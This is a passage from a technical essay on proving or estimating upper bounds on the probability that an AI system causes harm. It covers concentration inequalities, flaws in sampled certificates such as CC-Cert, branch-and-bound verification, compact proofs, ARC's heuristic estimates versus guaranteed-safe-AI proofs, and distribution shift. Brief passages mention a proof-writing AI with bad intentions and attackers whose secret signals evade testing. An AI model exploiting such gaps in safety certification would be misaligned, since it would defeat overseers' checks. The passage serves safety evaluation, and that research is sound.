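Every positive $h$ gives a valid bound, and we are free to pick the lowest. For a Poisson count with mean 10, $\mathbb{E}[e^{hN}] = \exp\{10(e^h-1)\}$. We therefore minimise $10(e^h-1)-30h$, whose derivative is zero when $e^h = 3$. The result is

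$$\Pr(N \ge 30) \le e^{20}\,3^{-30} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

| Inequality | What it uses | Bound | Times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Mean | 0.33 | 1.3 million |
| Cantelli | Mean and variance | 0.024 | 97,000 |
| Chernoff | Average of $e^{hN}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9 |

A valid upper bound can be lower than a Gaussian estimate. For 90 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the Chernoff bound is $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$, which is about seven times the true probability but less than a tenth of the Gaussian estimate.

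### Why the bound is close for sums

For a sum of $n$ independent, identically distributed terms, the Chernoff bound is $e^{-nI(a)}$, where $I$ is the rate function, so by Cramér's theorem it has the right exponent. *Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* (2023) relies on this when it treats finding the test with the best Chernoff bound as essentially the same as finding the best test.

Cramér's reweighting shows where the factor of nine comes from. With weights proportional to $3^k$, the count $k$ becomes Poisson with mean 30, and undoing the reweighting gives an exact formula:

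$$\Pr(N \ge 30) = e^{20}\,3^{-30} \sum_{k \ge 30} \tilde P(k)\,3^{-(k-30)},$$

where $\tilde P$ is the reweighted distribution. The Chernoff bound replaces the sum with 1. In fact the sum is about 0.107, because the reweighted count equals 30 only 7.3% of the time and higher counts quickly stop mattering.

The factor by which the Chernoff bound exceeds the true probability grows only like the square root of the number of terms. If the mean is 100 and the threshold is 300, the bound is $5 \times 10^{-57}$, which is about 29 times too high. This error is small compared with that of the Gaussian approximation, which can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. For an exactly Gaussian quantity, the Chernoff bound at six standard deviations is $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, about 15 times the true probability. Using the bound to certify a probability of one in a billion requires a threshold 6.4 standard deviations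 from the mean rather than 6.0.

### Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities

Few quantities have a simple formula for $\mathbb{E}[e^{hX}]$, but a Chernoff bound needs only an upper bound on this average. *Concentration of Empirical First-Passage Times* (2025) illustrates that replacing the true average with a larger function still gives a valid, though weaker, bound.

Hoeffding's inequality gets its upper bound from the range of each term. Let $S$ be a sum of independent terms $X_1, \dots, X_n$, with $X_i$ always between $a_i$ and $b_i$. Each term satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e^{h(X_i-\mathbb{E}X_i)}] \le e^{h^2(b_i-a_i)^2/8}$. Multiplying these and choosing the best $h$ gives

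$$\Pr(S - \mathbb{E}S \ge s) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2s^2}{\sum_i (b_i-a_i)^2}\right).$$

The terms can have different distributions, and nobody needs to know their variances.

Bennett's inequality does use the variances. It assumes that the terms are independent, that no term ever exceeds its own mean by more than $M$, and that the variances add up to at most $v$. Then

$$\Pr(S - \mathbb{E}S \ge s) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{v}{M^2}\,g\!\left(\frac{Ms}{v}\right)\right), \qquad g(u) = (1+u)\ln(1+u)-u.$$

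Both inequalities also need the mean of the sum, or an upper limit on it, to tell how far away the threshold is.

Hoeffding's bound is much looser than Bennett's for rare features. For 30 or more of the thousand features behind the Poisson count, Hoeffding's bound is $e^{-0.8}$, or 45%, which is worse than Markov's. It uses only the range of each feature, and a thousand terms with range 1 could have a total variance as high as 250, while the actual total is 9.9. With $M = 1$ and $v = 10$, Bennett's inequality gives $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$, the same as the Chernoff bound for the Poisson count.

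### What can replace independence

Markov's inequality holds for any nonnegative quantity. The bounds for sums also need a condition such as independence, because the exponential of a sum is a product, and the average of a product does not generally equal the product of the averages. *Thermodynamic Concentration Inequalities* (2026) makes this requirement explicit when it extends a bound from one experimental run to the mean of several independent runs.

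If all thousand features are active together on 1% of inputs and inactive otherwise, the mean count is still 10. But the count reaches 30 on 1% of inputs, over 4,000 times more often than the bound allows. So a Chernoff bound that falsely assumes independence can fail as badly as a product of probabilities.

Negative association is a safe substitute. Joag-Dev and Proschan's product inequality then gives

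$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i e^{hX_i}\Big] \le \prod_i \mathbb{E}[e^{hX_i}] \quad \text{for } h > 0,$$

so the Chernoff, Hoeffding and Bennett bounds all survive.

A martingale structure also works, meaning that the terms come in order and each has mean zero given everything before it. If each term's range is also known, Hoeffding's bound on the exponential average holds at every step, whatever the earlier steps produced, so we can multiply the bounds together. But someone has to establish that the conditional means are zero, and for a score that a language model builds up token by token, this may be no easier than establishing independence.

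McDiarmid's inequality moves the requirement from the terms to the inputs. Let $f$ be any function of independent inputs, and suppose that changing input $i$ alone changes $f$ by at most $D_i$. Then

$$\Pr(f - \mathbb{E}f \ge s) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2s^2}{\sum_i D_i^2}\right).$$

The activations inside $f$ can depend on each other in any way. Wu and Hilton's benchmark meets the independence condition because it draws each token separately, but ordinary prose doesn't meet it. And if one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, $D_i$ is large.

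### Exponential averages estimated from samples

The Chernoff formula does not give a guaranteed upper bound if the average of $e^{hX}$ is estimated from sampled inputs. In the Poisson example, $e^{hN} = 3^N$, and about 95% of its average comes from inputs with 22 or more active features. Only one input in 1,400 has that many, so a sample of 1,000 contains none about half the time. When it contains none, the sampled average is typically about 18 times too low, and the formula gives a value near $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$, half the true probability.

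Choosing $h$ from the same data makes the sampled bound much less reliable. If every sampled value lies below the threshold, increasing $h$ can bring the bound as close to zero as we like.

In *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (2014), Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette worked out when such averages can be trusted. At high rates, the largest sampled value determines almost the whole sum. For a Gaussian quantity, the highest usable rate grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, and ordinary error bars stop being valid at half that rate. For a standard normal score with a threshold of 6, the best rate is 6, and the average comes mostly from scores near 6. Scores above 6 occur about once in a billion inputs, so estimating the average takes nearly as many inputs as counting failures directly.

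Heavy tails are even more misleading. With a power-law tail, the true exponential average is infinite, so there is no Chernoff bound, but the average over any finite sample is finite. Physicists face a similar problem when they infer energy differences from exponential averages of measured work. *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences* (2011) reports that in large systems the measurements yield only typical values, and that increasing their number proportionally barely reduces the bias.

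Convergence is fast for bounded quantities, and Rohwer and colleagues got accurate results from just 20 samples of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. Twenty flips of that coin almost certainly include both heads and tails, but 20 runs of a model that fails once in a million runs would almost certainly include no failures.

No correction can fix this without some assumption about the tail. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) draws on a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage, which implies that valid estimation of a mean is impossible unless we know a limit on some moment in advance. Even a bounded range doesn't make very small upper bounds valid. Suppose a method reliably gives a bound below $2/n$ from $n$ samples of some harmless quantity. If two inputs in every $n$ are changed into failures, a sample of $n$ still contains no failures about 14% of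 the time. The method then gives the same bound, which is now too low, so it can't be a 95% upper confidence bound.

### CC-Cert

The clearest case of this in machine learning is a method for certifying image classifiers. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, asked how likely a random transformation, such as a rotation of up to 10 degrees, is to change a classifier's answer. Let $d$ be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities on the original image. Let $Z$ be the largest change that the transformation makes to any class probability. If $Z < d$, the gap can't close and the answer stays the same. The Chernoff bound then limits the risk:

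$$\Pr(Z \ge d) \le e^{-td}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}].$$

CC-Cert estimates the average from 200 random transformations and takes the lowest result over 500 values of $t$ up to 10,000. It does this 30 times, keeps the highest result and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

Pautov and colleagues recognise that a sampled mean can be too low. They prove that the chance of an underestimate is below $10^{-14}$, but the proof assumes that the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about equal to its mean. The proof also treats $t$ as fixed, while the algorithm chooses the $t$ that minimises each sampled bound, so the optimizer's curse applies.

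Suppose that one rotation in 100,000 changes the answer and the others barely affect the probabilities. For large $t$, the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is then about 316 times its mean, and the theorem allows an underestimate 99.9% of the time. There is a 94% chance that all 6,000 sampled rotations are harmless. If each of them leaves $Z$ at least 0.01 below $d$, the algorithm can report a number as low as about $e^{-100}$, although the true risk is $10^{-5}$. The 6,000 harmless samples alone support a 95% confidence upper bound of about one in 2,000.

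The paper nevertheless reports certificates at $10^{-10}$. For a normally trained classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the method certified 64.6% of 500 test images against rotation at that level. The classifier labelled 73.4% of the images correctly at every rotation in a grid of test values. Pautov and colleagues take small gaps between these two percentages as a sign that the bounds are tight, but a coarse grid can't test a claim about one transformation in ten billion.

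In two of the 36 comparisons, both of scaling combined with a brightness change, the certified share was higher than the share that survived the grid. If both figures cover the same 500 images, the method certified at least one image on which a grid transformation had fooled the classifier. The probability of drawing that exact transformation may be zero, but similar ones would probably fool the classifier too, and it's hard to believe that their total probability is less than $10^{-10}$.

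The method is still in use. He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, use it with 100 samples and 10 repetitions to compare networks with some weights removed. They warn that an underestimate could lead to false certification, and rely on the repetitions to prevent it. The scores may well rank networks sensibly, but a safety argument couldn't use them as upper bounds.

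### Gaussian inputs and the Lipschitz constant

There is a legitimate way to bound an exponential average without sampling the tail. A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance its input moves. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) states the result for inputs that are independent standard normal variables:

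$$\Pr(F \ge \mathbb{E}F + t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2L^2}\right).$$

This is the Chernoff method again. The Lipschitz condition implies $\mathbb{E}[e^{h(F-\mathbb{E}F)}] \le e^{h^2L^2/2}$, and the best rate is $h = t/L^2$. (*Concentration of Measure Techniques and Applications* (2015) proves a version with a weaker constant by the same route.)

The bound has the shape of a Gaussian tail, with $L$ in place of the standard deviation $\sigma$ that a Gaussian fit would use, and this substitution makes it valid. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018) uses, bounds the variance of $F$ by the average squared slope of $F$. The slope never exceeds $L$, so $\sigma$ is at most $L$.

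The cost depends on how much larger $L$ is. For a linear function the two are equal, and the bound at six standard deviations is $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. If $L$ is twice $\sigma$, the bound rises to 1.1%. If $L$ is ten times $\sigma$, it is

$$e^{-36/200} \approx 0.84,$$

which is useless. To certify one in a billion, the threshold would then have to be 64 standard deviations above the mean.

Even a single rectifier neuron can have a tenfold gap between its Lipschitz constant and its standard deviation. Suppose the neuron outputs $\max(0, X-1.8)$, where $X$ is standard normal. It is active on 3.6% of inputs, and it has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The probability that its output lies at least six standard deviations above its mean is 0.8%, but a fitted Gaussian gives one in a billion. The Lipschitz bound on this probability is about a hundred times too high, and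 the Gaussian estimate is eight million times too low.

*On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) shows that every finite network with Lipschitz activation functions has tails of this kind when its inputs are Gaussian. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that multiplies two unbounded activations, because the gate's slope is unbounded, and the product of two Gaussians did have a much heavier tail. Applying the theorem also requires a value for $L$ proved from the weights, because slopes measured at sampled inputs can miss the steepest point. Language models don't meet the theorem's assumption about inputs, since theirs are not Gaussian vectors.

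### Certificates since CC-Cert

Recent work on language models sets less demanding probability targets. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's answer to a classification task survives at least 90% of harmless changes to the prompt, such as typos and different formatting. It compares certificates from Hoeffding's inequality with certificates from Chebyshev's, a two-sided relative of Cantelli's. On three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, Chebyshev's inequality certified between 8% and 32% of examples on average, and Hoeffding's between 0% and 12%. Correcting the average shift that the changes cause raised most of these figures, in one case from 9% to 56%.

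Chebyshev's inequality is cruder than Hoeffding's but gives the better bound here, because at a failure rate of 10% it needs a threshold only 3.2 standard deviations away. Hoeffding's inequality gets its strength from adding up many independent terms. Applied to a single bounded quantity, it never gives less than $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, for any threshold the quantity can reach. At a failure rate of one in a billion, Chebyshev's inequality would be useless. Zhou and colleagues call their certificates conservative.

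*Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) encloses a network between two linear functions of Gaussian inputs, without sampling. A linear function of Gaussian inputs is exactly Gaussian, so the normal tail involves no approximation. The calculation allows each of 3,200 units to vary by up to 4.47 standard deviations, and a union bound limits the chance that any unit exceeds this range to 2.5%. The tail of the final linear function accounts for another 2.5%. This is a real upper bound, though for a total failure probability of 5%.

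*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model produces harmful text. It builds on Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact confidence intervals for a proportion and include the rule of three as a special case. The algorithm first explores the continuations most likely to be harmful, and the main result is a lower bound that is useful even when the risk is extremely small. A lower bound can prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

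### The best bound given what is known

All of these inequalities use some facts and ignore others. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, ask instead for the lowest upper bound that the available facts can support. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all scenarios consistent with those facts, where a scenario consists of a possible system $f$ and a possible input distribution $\mu$. The best upper bound is the highest failure probability in the set:

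$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}) = \sup_{(f,\mu) \in \mathcal{A}} \mu[f \text{ fails}].$$

An upper bound is the best possible if any lower number would be wrong in some scenario that the known facts allow. Markov's inequality gives the best bound when we know only the mean and that the quantity can't be negative. Owhadi and colleagues explain this by comparing the distribution to weight on a seesaw that balances at the mean. To get as much weight as possible at or beyond the threshold without moving the balance point, we put that weight exactly at the threshold and the rest at zero. The Fréchet upper limit of 1% for 20 features is likewise the best bound when we know only how often each feature is active.

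Their main example is a small steel ball fired at a steel plate, where failure means the ball doesn't get through. The plate's thickness, the angle and the speed vary independently within known ranges, and the average hole area is at least 5.5 square millimetres. McDiarmid's inequality, which uses only how much each input can change the hole's area, bounds the failure probability at 66.4%. The best possible bound from the same facts is 43.7%. If we also know the formula for the hole's area, the best bound drops to 37.9%.

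The worst scenario also shows what to measure next. In the last calculation, the plate in that scenario is either at its thinnest or at its thickest, while the angle and speed each have a single value. Better information about the thickness should therefore lower the bound, but reducing the largest possible angle would not.

The same approach gives a decision rule. If the highest failure probability in $\mathcal{A}$ is within the acceptable limit, the system is safe. If even the lowest is above the limit, the system is unsafe. Otherwise the facts aren't enough to decide whether the system is safe, and the owners of the engineering assistant would probably be in this position.

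The 37.9% comes from a numerical search for the worst scenario, so it is too low if the search missed that scenario. Owhadi and colleagues mark such results with a special equals sign to distinguish them from theorems. They prove that, in this example, the search need only consider distributions with at most two values per input. That makes the search manageable for three inputs, but a language model has vastly more.

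Suppose the analyst knows the mean and standard deviation of a harm score exactly, and the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean. The best upper bound from those two numbers alone is Cantelli's, $1/37$ or 2.7%. Gaussian extrapolation gives one in a billion, and the difference of more than seven orders of magnitude comes entirely from the assumed shape. Facts about the network could close most of that gap. If the analyst can prove that the score is a sum of independent terms, none of which exceeds its own mean by more than a twentieth of the score's standard deviation, Bennett's inequality lowers the bound to $7 \times 10^{-8}$.

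## Bounds proved from a network's weights

Chernoff and similar bounds rely on facts about a network that samples can't establish, such as a proved Lipschitz constant. A verifier can prove such facts from the weights, because they determine the network's output on every input. With unlimited computing time, the verifier could compute the exact failure probability on any specified distribution. In practice, it has to skip most of that computation and still produce a valid upper bound.

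### Interval arithmetic on two neurons

Interval arithmetic replaces each input with a range and works out, layer by layer, the range that every neuron can reach. Consider a network with two inputs and two rectifier neurons:

$$a = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2), \qquad b = \max(0,\, x_1-x_2), \qquad y = a+b.$$

Let the inputs be independent and uniform between $-1$ and 1, and call an output harmful if $y$ exceeds 1.5. Both sums lie between $-2$ and 2, so $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4.

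This range is valid but loose, since $y$ never exceeds 2. $a$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $b$ only when $x_2 = -1$, but interval arithmetic keeps only their separate ranges, so it allows both to be 2 at once. The layer-by-layer estimates described earlier also lose relations between neurons, but they assume independence instead, which can make an estimate too high or too low. Interval arithmetic assumes the worst case, so its upper limit can be too high but never too low.

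Tighter methods, such as the widely used CROWN, carry linear functions of the inputs through the network. For $z$ between $-2$ and 2, $\max(0,z)$ never exceeds $z/2+1$. Applying this to both neurons gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1 = x_1+2.$$

Now $x_2$ cancels and the limit on $y$ falls from 4 to 3. The same line also bounds the probability of harm, because $y$ can exceed 1.5 only when $x_1$ exceeds $-0.5$, which happens 75% of the time. The true probability of harm is $9/64$, or 14.1%.

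### Branch and bound

To get closer, a verifier can cut the input region into boxes and bound the output on each one. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe an algorithm that repeats three steps. It picks the undecided boxes with the highest probability and computes output bounds for them. If the bounds show that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the algorithm sets it aside. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again. At any moment,

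$$\Pr(\text{unsafe boxes}) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \Pr(\text{unsafe boxes}) + \Pr(\text{undecided boxes}).$$

The upper bound counts every undecided box as entirely harmful. It is valid whenever the output bounds are valid, so the algorithm can stop at any time.

In the two-neuron example, plain interval arithmetic gives these results for equal squares:

| Squares | Lower bound on harm | Upper bound on harm |
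|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 16 | 0% | 25% |
| 256 | 7.0% | 19.5% |

If the verifier certifies every box as safe, the upper bound is zero, which no number of failure-free samples could prove. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range in half gives 4 boxes for two inputs, 32 for five, and about $10^{236}$ for a 784-pixel black-and-white image.

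### How far the verifiers get

A standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between uncrewed aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Boetius and colleagues used a desktop computer without a graphics card to bound how often three of these networks violate a safety property on uniformly random inputs. An older program had already computed the exact rates in 4.5 to 12.5 hours.

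| Network | Exact rate | Upper bound after 10 seconds | Upper bound after 1 minute | Upper bound after 1 hour | Lower bound after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 2.92% | 2.26% | 1.75% | 1.12% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 3.31% | 1.55% | 0.29% | 0.08% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4.13% | 3.10% | 2.57% | 1.97% |

Increasing the running time from one minute to an hour narrowed the gap between the lower and upper bounds by a factor of 2.6 for two of the networks and about 7 for the other. Ordinary sampling could also measure failure rates this high in moments. The proof adds certainty, except that Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors. These errors hardly matter when the failure probability is 1%. But in single-precision arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so a program that subtracts the safe probability from 1 could not reliably certify a failure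 probability of one in a billion.

The algorithm's running time seems to depend more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons. With a ten-neuron network that predicts income from census data, it handled seven inputs in under 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four inputs, enlarging the network to 10,000 neurons barely changed the running time, though the larger networks may not have learned anything more complicated. The eight census variables allow 2.4 billion combinations, about as many as there are two-token inputs to the small language models in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

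*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improves the choice of cuts by sampling points near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and fitting a decision tree to them, so that large boxes cover the easy regions. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the method took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes, and its upper bounds on the failure probability were between 1.5% and 8.7%. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons, the gap between the upper and lower bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points.

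Longer runs would tighten these figures, because Li and colleagues stopped splitting boxes below a minimum probability. Their starting box also leaves out the far tails of the Gaussian inputs. They suggest a box containing more than 99.999% of the probability, and the upper bound can't fall below the probability outside it. To certify a bound of one in a billion, they would need a much larger box and have to decide almost all of it.

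For networks with thousands of inputs, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead. Each split separates the inputs that activate a neuron from those that don't, so the neuron's rectifier is exactly linear on either side. Wang and Tsiotras test whether a classifier keeps its answer with a probability of at least 95% when slight Gaussian noise is added to an image. For a network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons (roughly 12.6 million weights), trained on small colour photographs, the method settled every test case in about seven seconds on average. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, were harder. The method settled only a third of the cases for the hardest one within the two-minute limit, and 57% on a benchmark that includes residual networks.

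These last results rest partly on sampling, so they are not full proofs. The theory is exact, but the probability of each branch is hard to calculate in thousands of dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it from samples and report a confidence level, usually above 99.99%. If 180 noisy copies of an image all kept the right label, that would support the same 95% claim at the same confidence, without any analysis of the weights. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) also replaces proof with high-confidence guarantees in order to scale.

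The largest networks in this work have around ten million weights, but the bounds that don't rely on sampling cover at most nine inputs. None of these studies includes a language model.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

General-purpose verifiers don't use information about how a particular network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such information could shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, each with a single attention layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance.

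The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a brute-force proof can run the model on all of them.

A shorter proof uses the structure of attention. If the model is right on certain related sequences that contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. The proof therefore has to check only those simpler sequences. Still shorter proofs avoid looping over every combination of three numbers. They bound parts of the calculation separately and assume that the worst cases coincide. The averages over all 151 models were:

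| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| At most three different numbers | $3.4 \times 10^{7}$ | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Shorter proof using the full explanation | $2.1 \times 10^{6}$ | 70.2% | 29.8% |

The second proof takes four million times less computation than brute force, but its bound on the error rate is nearly 60 times too high. It proves an accuracy of 95%, while the true accuracy is 99.92%, and that difference is enormous for someone who cares about rare failures. Some of the 102 proof strategies proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation generally gave better bounds.

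Later work extended the approach to other components. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how a rectifier layer helps a network add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and supports the explanation with a formal proof instead of checking every input. A person still had to write each of these proofs for a particular model and task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove that bottleneck. A crosscoder is an automatically learned dictionary of features that describes a network's activations at several layers at once. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes, and studies this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The resulting bounds for the whole model are vacuous, meaning they rule nothing out, and only the bounds within a single layer are useful. Even a successful proof of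 this kind would concern the average loss on the training data, which a very rare catastrophe hardly affects.

### Why small unexplained errors add up

Suppose an explanation describes each layer well but leaves a small error $\delta$. Let $K$ be the most by which a layer can magnify an existing error. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the proved limit on the total error after layer $l$, the crosscoder proof uses the rule

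$$\varepsilon_l = K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $K = 2$, the limit after ten layers is 10.2, over a thousand times the error of a single layer. The real error is probably much smaller, because errors in different layers rarely line up in the most damaging way. But we can't use this to prove a tighter limit unless we also prove that such alignment is rare.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a one-layer network. A product of four matrices determines how much attention each number gets, and one pattern in that product is about 600 times stronger than the next. Keeping only this pattern causes little error. But if we simplify each matrix before multiplying, and assume the small errors combine in the worst way, the bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial. Multiplying out the matrices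 first fixes this, but the short proof was supposed to avoid that work.

They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. The errors may behave like noise, and most noise is harmless for no particular reason.

### Computational hardness

No method can avoid this much computation for every network. A rectifier network can evaluate a 3-CNF, the type of logical formula introduced earlier, and output 1 when the formula is true. If an output of 1 counts as a failure, the network's failure probability on random true-or-false inputs is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing this fraction exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

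Accepting an approximate bound does not make the problem much easier. Suppose a fast method always gave an upper bound within a factor of a thousand, or even $10^{30}$, of the true probability. The bound would be zero for a formula with no solution, because the true probability is zero, and positive for any other formula. The method would therefore decide whether a formula has a solution, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast algorithm can do this for every formula.

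This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier. It applies to estimates as well as bounds. On a hard network, a valid bound becomes loose, whereas a heuristic estimate may be wrong without any sign of it.

### The case for estimates

ARC concludes that heuristic estimates should replace proofs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu developed the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), and Hilton compared it with formal verification in a 2024 post. ARC also funded the compact proofs project, whose conclusion suggests using heuristic guarantees about typical cases instead of worst-case assumptions.

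The argument starts from the compounding errors. A proof has to rule out every unlucky coincidence among millions of weights, whereas someone making a heuristic estimate can assume there are none until they find evidence of one. Cumulant propagation, a heuristic method of this kind, is accurate on average for random networks, although Wu and colleagues consider exact calculation typically intractable. A worst-case proof for the same networks would probably give a useless bound.

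For trained networks, ARC argues that the information needed for the estimate is within reach because training found the weights with a limited amount of computation. A second process, running alongside training and using about as much computation, might record why each change to the weights helped. ARC would accept doubling the computation to avoid catastrophe. The resulting explanation could be as large as the network and unreadable to humans, but an algorithm would use it to produce the estimate.

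An example from ARC shows the risk. An estimator starts with only an explanation that suggests a network's average output is zero. It then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. ARC holds that it should now estimate the average as $100/2^n$, where $n$ is the number of input bits, because nothing in the explanation connects those inputs to the rest. For $n = 100$ this is about $10^{-28}$. If an output of 1 meant harm and the network always produced it, the true probability of harm would be 1, and a single random test would have exposed the danger. ARC expects that a short explanation exists whenever a network always returns 1, but the estimate is safe only if someone finds that explanation.

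### The case for proofs

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the opposing programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.

A certificate has two advantages over an estimate. First, nobody has to trust its author, because a small program can check every step, even if the proof is millions of lines long and came from an AI system with bad intentions. Second, it remains valid when used as a training target. A proved upper bound holds for every setting of the weights, so if training pushes the bound below one in a billion, the true probability on that distribution is below one in a billion too.

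Worst-case hardness is less of an obstacle if developers can choose what to build, because a system designed for verification does not have to contain the unexplained noise that prevents compact proofs. Developers could have an AI system write an ordinary program together with a proof that it is safe, or place a small, verified controller between a large model and the outside world.

The specification is the weak point, because nobody can write down a formal definition of large-scale harm or a model of the world accurate enough to predict it. ARC's programme has a similar problem because it needs a catastrophe detector. ARC hopes to use an AI system as the detector, but a formal proof about such a detector would have to analyse another large network.

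The advocates of proof are right that the owners of the engineering assistant need a proved bound if they want to claim that $p$ is below a limit. ARC's estimates may still be useful for training and detection, but neither approach can give the owners a useful bound today.

### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems became very good at formal proof in 2026. This removes one practical objection to compact proofs, that a person must write each by hand. AI systems could plausibly search for proofs tailored to individual networks, try thousands of ways to divide up the calculation, and verify the rounding errors that current tools ignore.

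Even a skilled prover may have no short proof to find. Most complexity theorists believe that NP differs from coNP. If so, then in any proof system, some formulas that have no solution also have no short proof of that fact. The corresponding networks never fail, but no short proof in that system can show it.

It is unknown whether trained networks resemble these hard cases. A mathematical conjecture can be stated in a sentence and may be true for a reason that fits in a paper, while a trained network has millions or billions of weights, and its good behaviour may depend on many of them at once. However short the proof, the bound on $p$ applies only to the distribution $D$ specified in the theorem.

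## Harmful inputs outside the fitted distribution

Suppose the owners of the engineering assistant obtain a valid proof that $p$ is at most one in a billion on the distribution $D$. They might then be tempted to make any of these claims:

1. Harm is rare on $D$. A random input from the test distribution causes it with probability at most one in a billion.
2. Harm is rare in use. The same limit holds for $D'$, the distribution of inputs that users actually send.
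3. Harm is absent. No input that the assistant accepts can cause it.

The proof supports only the claim about $D$. If no accepted input causes harm, then no harm will occur under $D$ or in use, but the absence of harm in those two settings almost never shows that every accepted input is harmless. An upper bound on the probability of harm under $D$ rules out every failure only if it is lower than the probability of the least likely input. For uniformly random 100-token prompts from a vocabulary of 48,000, the bound would have to be below about $10^{-468}$.

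The difference between testing and use can be too slight for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an image classifier on photographs with heavy random noise. The classifier got 57% of the photographs right when they added the noise in the computer's memory, but 10% right on publicly released copies compressed as JPEGs, although the two versions are hard to tell apart.

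### When no input becomes much more likely

Let $E$ be the set of inputs that cause harm, so that $D(E) = p$. Suppose that no input is more than $M$ times as likely in use as it was in testing. Adding up the harmful inputs gives

$$D'(E) = \sum_{x \in E} D'(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in E} M\,D(x) = Mp.$$

For example, suppose chemistry questions make up 1% of $D$, and a chemical company uses the assistant only for chemistry questions. Each chemistry question becomes 100 times more likely, so the bound rises from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-7}$. We can't tighten the bound without more information, because all the failures might be on chemistry questions.

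A factor of 100 is mild, but $M$ can be far larger for whole messages. If each of 100 independent tokens becomes up to 10% more likely, a message can become $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, times more likely. $M$ is infinite if users send even one input that $D$ could never produce.

*Where did D go*, a critique of ARC's research, gives examples that correspond to very different values of $M$. If testers run a system close to one data centre and customers use it all over the world, slow connections are more common in use than in testing, and $M$ may be moderate. If the deployed sensors report four significant figures and the test platform's sensors report three, most real readings never occur in testing, so $M$ is infinite. $M$ can also be infinite if an attacker uses a secret signal that the testers never thought of.

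Even a few attackers can account for nearly all of the risk. If a share $\lambda$ of messages comes from attackers who always cause harm, and the rest follow $D$, the probability of harm is $(1-\lambda)p + \lambda$, where $p$ is the probability of harm under $D$. With one such attacker's message per million, the probability of harm is about one in a million, a thousand times the bound on $p$.

### When the shift is small on average

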